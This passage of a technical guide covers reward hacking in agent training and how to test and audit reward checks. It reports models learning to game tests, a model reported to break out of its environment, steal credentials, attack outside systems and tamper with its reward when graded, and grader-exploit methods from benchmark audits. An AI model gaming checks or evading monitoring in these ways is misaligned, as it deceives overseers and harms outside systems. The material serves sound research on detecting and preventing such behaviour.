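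In another setting, the models learned about the methods only from about 70,000 artificial documents, such as invented blog posts, before reinforcement learning began. Both Olmo 3 models then learned to exploit the tests, but neither GPT-OSS model did. The GPT-OSS family had used exploits more readily in EleutherAI's imitation experiments, so susceptibility evidently depends on the training setup as well as the model.

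Task difficulty also mattered. Golechha and colleagues got more consistent hacking after they switched to harder problems and kept those that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a strong model, solved only about 5% of the time. This makes sense because a shortcut adds the most reward on tasks where honest work seldom earns any. However, both studies gave the models hints or documents about the flaws, so neither measures how often an agent would discover an unknown flaw in ordinary training.

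### Misbehaviour beyond the flawed task

An agent that learns to exploit one check might carry the habit to other tasks, or start to behave badly in ways unrelated to any check. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported the second, more worrying result in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). According to Golechha and colleagues, the Anthropic team gave a model knowledge of exploits through prompts or artificial documents, then trained it on coding tasks where the exploits worked. Models that learned to exploit the tests also misbehaved in unrelated evaluations. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly more generally.

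Golechha and colleagues tried to repeat the experiment with publicly available models and adapted versions of the same evaluations. The table shows results for the Olmo models that learned about the exploits from documents. The overall score combines several evaluations, two of which also appear separately in the table.

| Model and run | Overall misalignment | Framing a colleague | Disrupting monitoring |
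|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | 10.0% | 39% | 10% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | 6.3% | 25% | 9% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

The effect appears in some cases but not consistently. Most of the increase comes from the evaluation about framing a colleague. Compared with the same training with the exploits disabled, the increase was significant for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo. It was less clearly significant for the smaller Olmo, whose comparison model had also drifted slightly towards misbehaviour. In two of the four models, including the larger Olmo, the documents alone had raised the overall misalignment score before any reinforcement learning, an effect MacDiarmid and colleagues had not found. When the researchers accidentally combined documents and prompts, GPT-OSS 120B learned to exploit the tests, but its misalignment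 score fell.

As a safeguard, many training methods penalize a model for moving too far from its original version. In the replication, models trained with this penalty still learned to exploit the tests, but their written reasoning more often described a genuine attempt to solve the problem. The penalty could therefore cause a developer who relies on reading the reasoning to miss the hacking. Misalignment scores were lower in these runs.

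### A model that misbehaved when it expected a grade

In August 2026, Anthropic reported a larger experiment. Its researchers used large-scale reinforcement learning to train a Claude Opus-class model on 80 of the company's own environments that they knew were exploitable. They called the resulting model Hacker-Opus.

The model learned to exploit the checks, and in simulated security evaluations it went much further. It broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked outside systems to obtain an answer key. It would also tamper with its own reward. The checkpoint it was trained from never made unauthorised attacks in these simulations, so the training is a plausible cause. However, this comparison can't separate the effect of the flawed checks from the effect of so much additional training.

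Some of the simulations imitated real events. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation. In a simulation based on that incident, Hacker-Opus tried to get the answer key through Hugging Face and to take control of the grader.

According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, Hacker-Opus did no worse than the regular model on alignment tests that didn't involve hacking, benchmarks or grading. For example, it refused to help with a terrorist plot. It would help with such things if the prompt said that its answer would be graded and the environment contained a visible grader. Anthropic found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or obtain reward beyond the current episode.

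The experiments differ in how widely the misbehaviour spread. In MacDiarmid et al. and, less consistently, in its replication, it appeared in evaluations unrelated to the coding checks. In Hacker-Opus, it was severe but depended on a grader being present. The studies used different models, amounts of training and ways of introducing the exploits, so it isn't clear which difference matters.

Astral Codex Ten discusses a possible explanation from the blogger nostalgebraist. A model may carry a reflex, such as a clickbait writing style, from training into ordinary use because it produces the reflex without planning, but it may make elaborate plans to obtain a score only when there is a score to obtain. The blog describes this as slightly reassuring, because most ordinary conversations would be unaffected.

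The limited spread is less reassuring for agents, because their work can look much like a graded task. An agent that repairs software usually works with tests, and one that processes expense claims may know that someone reviews its decisions. The limited spread also makes the problem harder to detect, because a model like Hacker-Opus can pass behavioural tests that don't mention a grade.

Reward hacking also should not be blamed for every serious incident. Anthropic examined cybersecurity incidents involving its own models and could not identify a single root cause.

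### Measuring whether a model follows the grader

An agent that follows the grader and one that follows its developer behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants. To tell them apart, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) changes what a model believes about the grader. The paper defines reward-seeking as how much those beliefs affect the model's behaviour. Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking because a reward-seeking model can do exactly what its developer wants when the grader rewards it.

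The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, train two copies of a model on artificial documents that make opposite claims. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other's, these preferences are reversed. They then give both copies the same task and compare their choices. They avoid putting the claims in the prompt because a model might recognise them as a test and choose whatever it thinks the evaluator wants.

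They applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one coding task, the model could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
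| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader would reward. A separate experiment used 14 coding evaluations and harmless style choices, such as the type of quotation marks. During training, the model also generally became more likely to follow the grader over users or developers in this experiment. Its response to disagreements between other authorities changed comparatively little, so it had not simply become more responsive to everything in the documents.

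The o3 results don't show how much faulty checks contributed, because they compare earlier and later versions from one run. Højmark and colleagues tested this more directly with GPT-OSS 120B, comparing the ordinary model with a version that other researchers had trained to exploit tests. The documents about the grader shifted the ordinary model's behaviour by 33 percentage points on average, and the other model's by 86. Training a model to exploit tests can therefore make it more sensitive to graders in general. Anthropic observed something similar in Hacker-Opus.

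Højmark and colleagues argue that reward-seeking may be hard to remove by adding more training tasks. If the model correctly predicts what each new check rewards, it gets the full reward, so training puts no pressure on its underlying tendency to change.

### Telling the model that the shortcut is allowed

Inoculation prompting, which MacDiarmid and colleagues were among the first to test, is one way to limit the wider damage. Developers tell the model in the training prompt that exploiting the check is acceptable for this task. A model that exploits the check is then following its instructions, so training is less likely to reinforce a general habit of ignoring what people want.

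Earlier work by Owain Evans and colleagues, recounted in Astral Codex Ten, supports the idea. They trained a model to write insecure code and found that it became malicious in unrelated conversations. The model could write insecure code without this wider change if the user had asked for it as part of a cybersecurity class.

Højmark and colleagues describe inoculation prompting as a partial remedy and cite later work in which it still led to undesirable behaviour elsewhere. The technique also doesn't fix the check, so an agent trained this way on the date parser may be less likely to misbehave in other settings but can still learn to pass the tests without repairing the parser.

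## Testing a check before training and auditing it during training

A check can accept an empty reply or reject every correct repair even if it looks sensible to the person who wrote it. Designers can find many of these faults before training by running the check on results they already know to be right or wrong. Other faults appear only after the agent learns new behavior, so designers also have to audit the check during training.

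### Eight tests before training

The designer should run these tests on every task, in this order.

| Test | Correct verdict | Likely causes of a wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The reference solution | Accept | The check is too strict, the environment is broken, or the reference solution is wrong |
| The untouched starting state | Reject | The check ignores the requested change, or the task was complete from the start |
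| An agent that does nothing | Reject | The check treats missing output as success |
| An agent that makes random valid tool calls | Reject | Guessing is too easy |
| An agent that lists every possible answer | Reject | The check looks for the right answer and ignores the wrong ones beside it |
| Deliberately wrong results | Reject | The check leaves out a requirement |
| Different correct results | Accept | The check demands one particular method or format |
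| All of these again, in fresh environments | The same as before | The verdict depends on chance, timing or data left over from an earlier run |

The reference solution comes first because a check that rejects everything would pass the next five tests. Checks written by AI agents often have this fault. In *VerifierBench* (2026), a benchmark of such checks, 87.9% to 96.0% of the false rejections analysed came from checks that rejected every test case for their task. In the cases the researchers examined closely, the checks had requirements that the task did not. The agents had tested their checks, but either tried only solutions that met those extra requirements or never confirmed that any valid solution passed.

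Scoring the untouched starting state tests only the check, while running an agent that does nothing also tests whether the surrounding software can handle an empty reply or a missing file. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents keep extending their own code, gives zero reward if the build fails, a group of tests runs fewer cases than it should, or grading takes too long. An agent therefore can't pass by preventing the tests from running.

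An agent that acts at random may occasionally pass the check. If the expense task only required the agent to approve or refuse a claim, random decisions would be right about half the time, and training could reward an agent for approving everything. Requiring the correct amount makes a lucky pass much less likely.

Deliberately wrong results for the €412 claim include paying €412, paying €362 to another employee, and entering €362 while promising €412 in the message. Different correct results include the one-line and two-line ledger entries. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for assistants in changing environments, created cases like these by altering reference actions in ways known to keep the result valid or make it invalid.

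The designer's labels can also be wrong, so *VerifierBench* audited its own reference checks and test cases with six procedures, including replaying solutions, repeating runs and mutation testing.

### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu and colleagues compiled a longer list, the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, from a study of 17 widely used benchmarks, earlier reports of faults and their own experience. The first part covers task validity, meaning that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability the task is supposed to measure. The second part covers outcome validity, meaning that an agent passes the check if and only if it has completed the task. The third part covers reporting, including whether developers disclose known weaknesses and the uncertainty in their results.

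To keep tasks valid, the designer should specify tool versions, detect outages in online services, clear old data between tasks and keep the answers away from the agent. The environment should not change over time, and an automatic solver should be able to complete the task. The designer should also investigate strange results in a trial run. If agents consistently fail easy tasks, those tasks may be impossible, and if they succeed only on difficult ones, the difficult tasks may have a shortcut.

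The items for outcome validity depend on what the agent produces.

| Type of outcome | What the designer should confirm |
|---|---|
| A text answer that code compares with a known one | Equivalent wordings pass, but a negated answer, a guess or a list of every answer does not |
| A text answer that a model grades | The grader is accurate, consistent and in agreement with people, and it resists manipulation |
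| Code | People have reviewed the tests, generated inputs include unusual cases and affect the output, and results don't vary between runs |
| Changed records or files | Every successful final state passes, the check covers records that should stay the same, and a trivial change fails |
| An answer that requires several steps of reasoning | The instructions give the required format, and guessing rarely works |
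| A quality score without a known right answer | The agent can't raise the score without doing the task |

Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten benchmarks. They found problems with task validity in seven, problems with outcome validity in seven, and gaps in reporting in all ten. Their project website, *Establishing Best Practices for Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, gives each benchmark's scores, which are the percentages of applicable items it meets. The last column of the table lists errors that the researchers measured or cited.

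| Benchmark | Outcome | Task | Reporting | Effect on measured performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-bench | 100 | 90 | 92 | – |
| Cybench | 100 | 100 | 69 | – |
| GAIA | 100 | 60 | 54 | – |
| τ-bench | 50 | 100 | 46 | Up to 40% too high |
| OSWorld | 67 | 80 | 46 | 28% too low on Chrome tasks |
| SWE-Lancer | 50 | 80 | 54 | An agent could score 100% without doing any task |
| SWE-bench Verified | 50 | 100 | 31 | 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions were wrong |
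| BIRD | 50 | 60 | 46 | – |
| WebArena | 50 | 40 | 46 | 1.4% to 5.2% too high |
| KernelBench | 0 | 80 | 54 | 31% too high |

These scores weight every item equally, so a high score can hide a fatal flaw. SWE-Lancer meets 80% of the items for task validity, but it fails to keep the agent away from the tests, which is enough to make its results meaningless. A designer should therefore require that all items like this one be met.

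The researchers also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, the benchmark of attacks on websites. Besides the log search that accepted the word "SLEEP", they found a fault in a task where the agent must make a web application contact a forbidden server. Agents passed this part in every trial run, which was suspicious. They could reach the server directly from the same internal network, without attacking the application. Closing that route lowered success rates by 10%. Applying the whole checklist reduced the overestimate of performance by 33 percentage points, and cybersecurity experts confirmed the result.

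Zhu and colleagues warn that the checklist may be incomplete because it reflects benchmarks that leading AI companies used between January 2024 and March 2025. They also wrote it for evaluating agents, and a check used in training has different requirements.

### When a benchmark check becomes a reward

If developers disclose a flaw in a benchmark, readers can allow for its effect on the scores. The checklist's reporting items can't compensate for a flaw in a check used for training, because training reinforces whatever the check accepts, even if the flaw is disclosed.

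Training also gives the agent many more chances to find a flaw than a benchmark does. A run of 500 updates with 512 attempts each has 256,000 attempts. If one attempt in 10,000 exploits a flaw, a benchmark run of a few hundred attempts will probably miss it, while the training run will include about 26 examples even if rewards don't make the exploit more common. But some faults matter less in training. A task whose check rejects everything lowers every agent's benchmark score, but in training it only wastes computing time, because a group of attempts with equal scores produces no update.

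*Gaia2* describes a check that failed in this way when it was used as a training reward. On search tasks, the agent learned to fill its tool calls with increasingly complex code, which led the model grader to accept wrong results. The team then added a general requirement about the style of the agent's output, and the problem did not return in later experiments.

### Searching for flaws deliberately

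A designer can look for such flaws before training by attacking the check. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) describes an audit of eight AI benchmarks that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, published in April. Without solving a single task, their program scored 100% on six of them (approximately, in one case), about 98% on GAIA and 73% on OSWorld.

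*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces BenchJack, an automatic scanner that directs a coding agent to find flaws in a benchmark in three stages. The agent first works out how the benchmark grades attempts and where its own output could influence the grader. It then searches for eight classes of flaw. Finally, it builds an attack and runs it through the benchmark's official software. The attack may use only information and actions that an ordinary agent would have.

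On ten benchmarks, BenchJack found 219 flaws and achieved near-perfect scores on nine, again without solving a task. One of the nine was MLE-bench, which has a perfect score for outcome validity on the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, so a good checklist result doesn't replace testing a benchmark by attacking it. The BenchJack team's checklist of 30 questions suggests repairs for each class of flaw.

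| Class of flaw | Repair |
|---|---|
| The agent and the grader share an environment | Grade copies of the agent's files in a separate environment |
| The agent can reach the answers | Remove answers and grading criteria from its files, and restrict internet access |
| The grader runs the agent's output as code | Treat the output as data in a fixed format |
| The agent's text can instruct a model grader | Separate this text clearly from the grader's instructions, and compare verdicts with rule-based checks |
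| Text matching is too loose | Require exact or nearly exact matches for short answers |
| The scoring leaves out a requirement | Try empty replies on every task, and confirm that every part of the check runs |
| The grader trusts a result that the agent could have altered | Compute the result outside the agent's environment |
| The agent has unnecessary permissions | Grant only what the task needs |

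The number of flaws is a poor measure of the damage they can do. Gaps in the scoring were common, but many affected only one task, while a flaw in a shared environment could make every task in a benchmark exploitable. In SWE-bench, for example, the grading software restored the official test files but kept other files the agent had added, some of which could change the reported test results.

*Multi-step SWE* includes several of these repairs. Its grader rebuilds each program from the agent's source code and ends any processes the agent left running. Where speed matters, it generates new inputs during grading and tests correctness and speed on different inputs, so a program can't return stored answers. The developers also attacked their own checks while building them.

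After repairing a check, the designer should attack it again. Wang and colleagues had a second coding agent patch each benchmark, and almost all the original attacks then failed. But BenchJack found new attacks when it searched again, and the share of exploitable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks. Three rounds of attack and repair brought that share below 10% on all four, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld. The benchmarks that were hard to repair had weaknesses in their basic design, such as running the agent and the grader in the same process.

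Even a share of zero means only that this attacker found nothing more. Claude Code powered both the attacks and the repairs, so both could have missed the same flaw. A patch can also make a check too strict, so the designer should rerun the check on the reference solution and the other correct results.

BenchJack's agent had instructions to look for flaws, unlike an agent in ordinary training, but models also exploit flaws without such instructions. Wang and colleagues cite the coding model IQuest-Coder-V1, which scored 81.4% on SWE-bench but copied about a quarter of its correct answers from the projects' histories. They also cite METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which found reward hacking in more than 30% of its evaluation runs with two models from 2025.

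### Screening 15,000 tasks with a model

Examining thousands of training tasks by hand is too expensive. To prepare the tasks for their terminal agent, T1, Yang and colleagues first ran each reference solution in a fresh container to confirm that it passed. They then used a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, to judge the tasks on eight weighted criteria.

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| The instruction matches what the check requires | 20% |
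| The check is fair | 15% |
| The check covers the task | 10% |
| The reference solution is correct | 15% |
| The reference solution is reasonable | 10% |
| Two criteria for the quality of the instruction | 20% in total |
| The task is useful for training | 10% |

A task with a serious fault was rejected even if its average score was good. Every criterion except usefulness for training had a minimum score, and any of four faults led to outright rejection: a hidden requirement, leaked tests, a shortcut to the solution, or a check too weak to confirm that the agent had achieved the goal.

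The model accepted 5,902 tasks, judged 3,251 borderline and rejected 5,847. Yang and colleagues then repaired the instructions of 6,875 tasks and had those tasks audited again. Rewriting an instruction can make a hidden requirement explicit, but it can't strengthen a weak check. The first audit's three counts add up to 15,000, the size of the final collection, so they don't show how many rejected tasks were used in training.

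These counts are based on one model's judgments and are not measured error rates. The screening also can't protect the check during an episode. T1's check runs in the container that the agent controls, and nothing there detects tampering. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest making the test files read-only and verifying that they haven't changed.

A designer can measure how reliable automatic screening is by judging a sample of tasks in another way. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) describes artificial websites for training agents and an automatic analysis that finds and repairs impossible tasks. The same analysis measured the improvement, so its mistakes could have gone unnoticed. The paper therefore reports a second check, in which a separate program and the researchers' own audit judged 720 tasks sampled from 120 other environments. Tasks that the original analysis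 wrongly marked as possible made up 12.4% of the sample without the paper's method and 2.3% with it. A task counted only if both the program and the audit found it impossible, so the true figures may be higher.

### Estimating error rates by audit

Once the agent can produce some successful episodes, the designer can estimate how often the check is wrong. This requires separate random samples of accepted and rejected episodes. If the check accepts only 680 of 10,000 episodes, a single sample of 300 would include about 20 accepted ones, too few to estimate the rate of false accepts precisely.

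Two people should judge each episode independently, without knowing the check's result, and a third should settle any disagreement. They need to see the final files or records as well as the transcript.

Suppose they examine 300 accepted episodes and find no false accepts. The true share could still be above zero. The largest share $u$ that is reasonably compatible with this result is the one that would produce a clean sample of $n$ episodes only 5% of the time:

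$$(1-u)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad u = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

For $n=300$, the upper bound is about 1%. If the auditors instead find 6 false accepts, the best estimate is 2%, with an exact 95% confidence interval of 0.7% to 4.3%. The designer should plan for the upper end of this range.

These figures are shares of accepted episodes. To calculate $\alpha$, the chance that the check accepts a failure, the designer also needs the sample of rejected episodes. Suppose the check accepted 3,000 of 10,000 episodes, and the auditors found 6 failures among 300 accepted episodes and 15 successes among 300 rejected ones. Applying these shares to all 10,000 episodes gives the following estimates.

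| | Real successes | Real failures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 2,940 | 60 | 3,000 |
| Rejected | 350 | 6,650 | 7,000 |
| Total | 3,290 | 6,710 | 10,000 |

The check therefore accepts about 0.9% of real failures (60 of 6,710) and rejects about 10.6% of real successes (350 of 3,290). The agent's true success rate is about 33%, slightly higher than the check's 30%.

The intervals assume that the sampled episodes are independent. Sixteen attempts at one task are not independent, because a fault in that task's check can affect them all. Sampling 300 episodes from 300 tasks is much more informative than sampling 300 episodes from 20 tasks, so the designer should sample at most one episode per task where possible.

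### Why a clean audit expires

An audit describes the check's errors only on the episodes the agent produces at the time, so even an accurate audit can become outdated as training changes the agent. Suppose 1 in 1,000 accepted episodes relies on a shortcut. An audit of 300 accepted episodes has a 74% chance of missing it. If the odds of the shortcut among accepted episodes then double with each update, it will account for just over half of them after ten updates.

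Since the training record can't reveal this change, the designer needs further audits or a check that the agent has not trained on.

### A routine for the training run

The most useful episodes to audit are newly rewarded ones, in which the agent succeeds at a task it used to fail or earns reward in a new way. Shortcuts are likely to appear first in these episodes. The designer might audit 20 of them every 20 updates and investigate further if at least two are false accepts. If the true share of false accepts among them is 20%, this rule raises an alarm 93% of the time. At a share of 2%, it raises a false alarm about 6% of the time.

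Small audits can miss a slow change, so the designer should also apply a held-out check to a larger set of episodes. For the expense claim, this could be a month-end reconciliation that a different person wrote. Suppose the training check accepts 30% of episodes at the start and the held-out check accepts 27%. This 3-point gap is no cause for concern, because the two checks have different errors. If the figures later rise to 60% and 40%, much of the apparent improvement may be false.

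Such a gap doesn't prove that the agent is exploiting a flaw, because honest but faulty attempts can contribute to it, as they did in EleutherAI's experiments. The designer should therefore audit the episodes where the checks disagree.

A held-out check loses its independence if the designer uses it to choose between versions of the agent or to tune the training settings. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* kept its own audit out of both decisions and out of the repairs. Stopping a run because of the held-out check is also selection, so the final evaluation should use other tasks and checks.

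Changes in episode length can also reveal problems, though Yang and colleagues' experiments showed that longer episodes can have several causes. Shorter episodes can be a sign, for example, that the expense agent has stopped reading the policy. Training software that cancels slow attempts can hide an increase in length. In one step of Yang and colleagues' training, the software cancelled 48 of 561 attempts.

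Before the run begins, the designer should decide how to respond to these signals. It is tempting to explain away a bad audit later, when the reward is rising and the run has already cost a lot of money. The thresholds in this example are illustrative.

| Signal | Response |
|---|---|
| The agent has altered the check, its files or its result | Stop the run and repair the check |
| Two or more of 20 newly rewarded episodes are false accepts | Pause the run and audit 300 accepted episodes |
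| The gap between the training and held-out checks grows by more than 5 points | Pause the run and audit episodes on which the checks disagree |
| Average episode length rises or falls by half | Read 20 typical episodes before changing the reward |
| An audit confirms a fault in a single task | Drop the task until its check passes all eight tests |

The rule should also state when a paused run may continue. For example, the designer could let it continue if the larger audit finds at most 6 false accepts in 300 and no two have the same cause, since a shared cause would suggest a shortcut.

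After repairing a check, the designer should usually resume training from the last version of the agent that passed an audit, because the current version has already learned the shortcut. If it uses the shortcut in nearly every attempt, the repaired check will reject nearly all of them, and the agent will have little to learn from.

Some developers also correct rewards during training. *The Verification Horizon* reports that shortcuts could still help a coding agent pass after its developers had reduced the known leaks. The developers added a monitor that examines how the agent obtained its information in each episode and corrects the reward for suspicious successes. Wang and colleagues cite several studies in which detectors of reward hacking proved unreliable. The agent also learns to satisfy any monitor that changes its reward, so that monitor can't serve as the held-out check.

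### What audits cost and how auditors err

Careful audits take a lot of time. If an episode takes ten minutes to judge, two people who each judge the same 300 accepted and 300 rejected episodes need 200 hours in total. Having both also judge 20 new episodes every 20 updates adds about 167 hours over a run of 500 updates. At $80 an hour, all of this auditing costs about $29,000. That is about 1% of the $2.6 million that Xiaomi spent on reinforcement learning for its larger model, but it could exceed the training budget of a small project.

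A smaller project can still learn something useful from auditing 60 accepted episodes. If auditors find no false accepts, the upper bound on the rate of false accepts among accepted episodes is about 5%, at 95% confidence. Code can compare the records first, so people only review what it can't decide. A model can also pick out suspicious episodes for people to read, but the designer still needs a separate random sample to estimate an error rate.

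The auditors' own mistakes can distort the estimate, especially when the check rarely makes errors. If a single auditor wrongly marks 2% of correct episodes as failed, a perfect check will appear to have about 6 false accepts in 300 accepted episodes. If two auditors make such mistakes independently at that rate, both will mark the same correct episode as failed only 0.04% of the time.

However, counting only the episodes that both auditors flag would miss real faults. If each auditor independently notices 80% of the faults, both notice only 64%, while at least one notices 96%. A third person should therefore examine the disagreements.

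A second auditor doesn't help when both auditors miss the same errors. If neither knows the rule for century years, both will approve a date parser that accepts 29 February 2100. To find out what the auditors miss, the designer can mix results from the eight tests into the audit without telling them which they are. If the auditors approve a parser that the designer broke deliberately, they need better instructions before anyone relies on their verdicts about the check.
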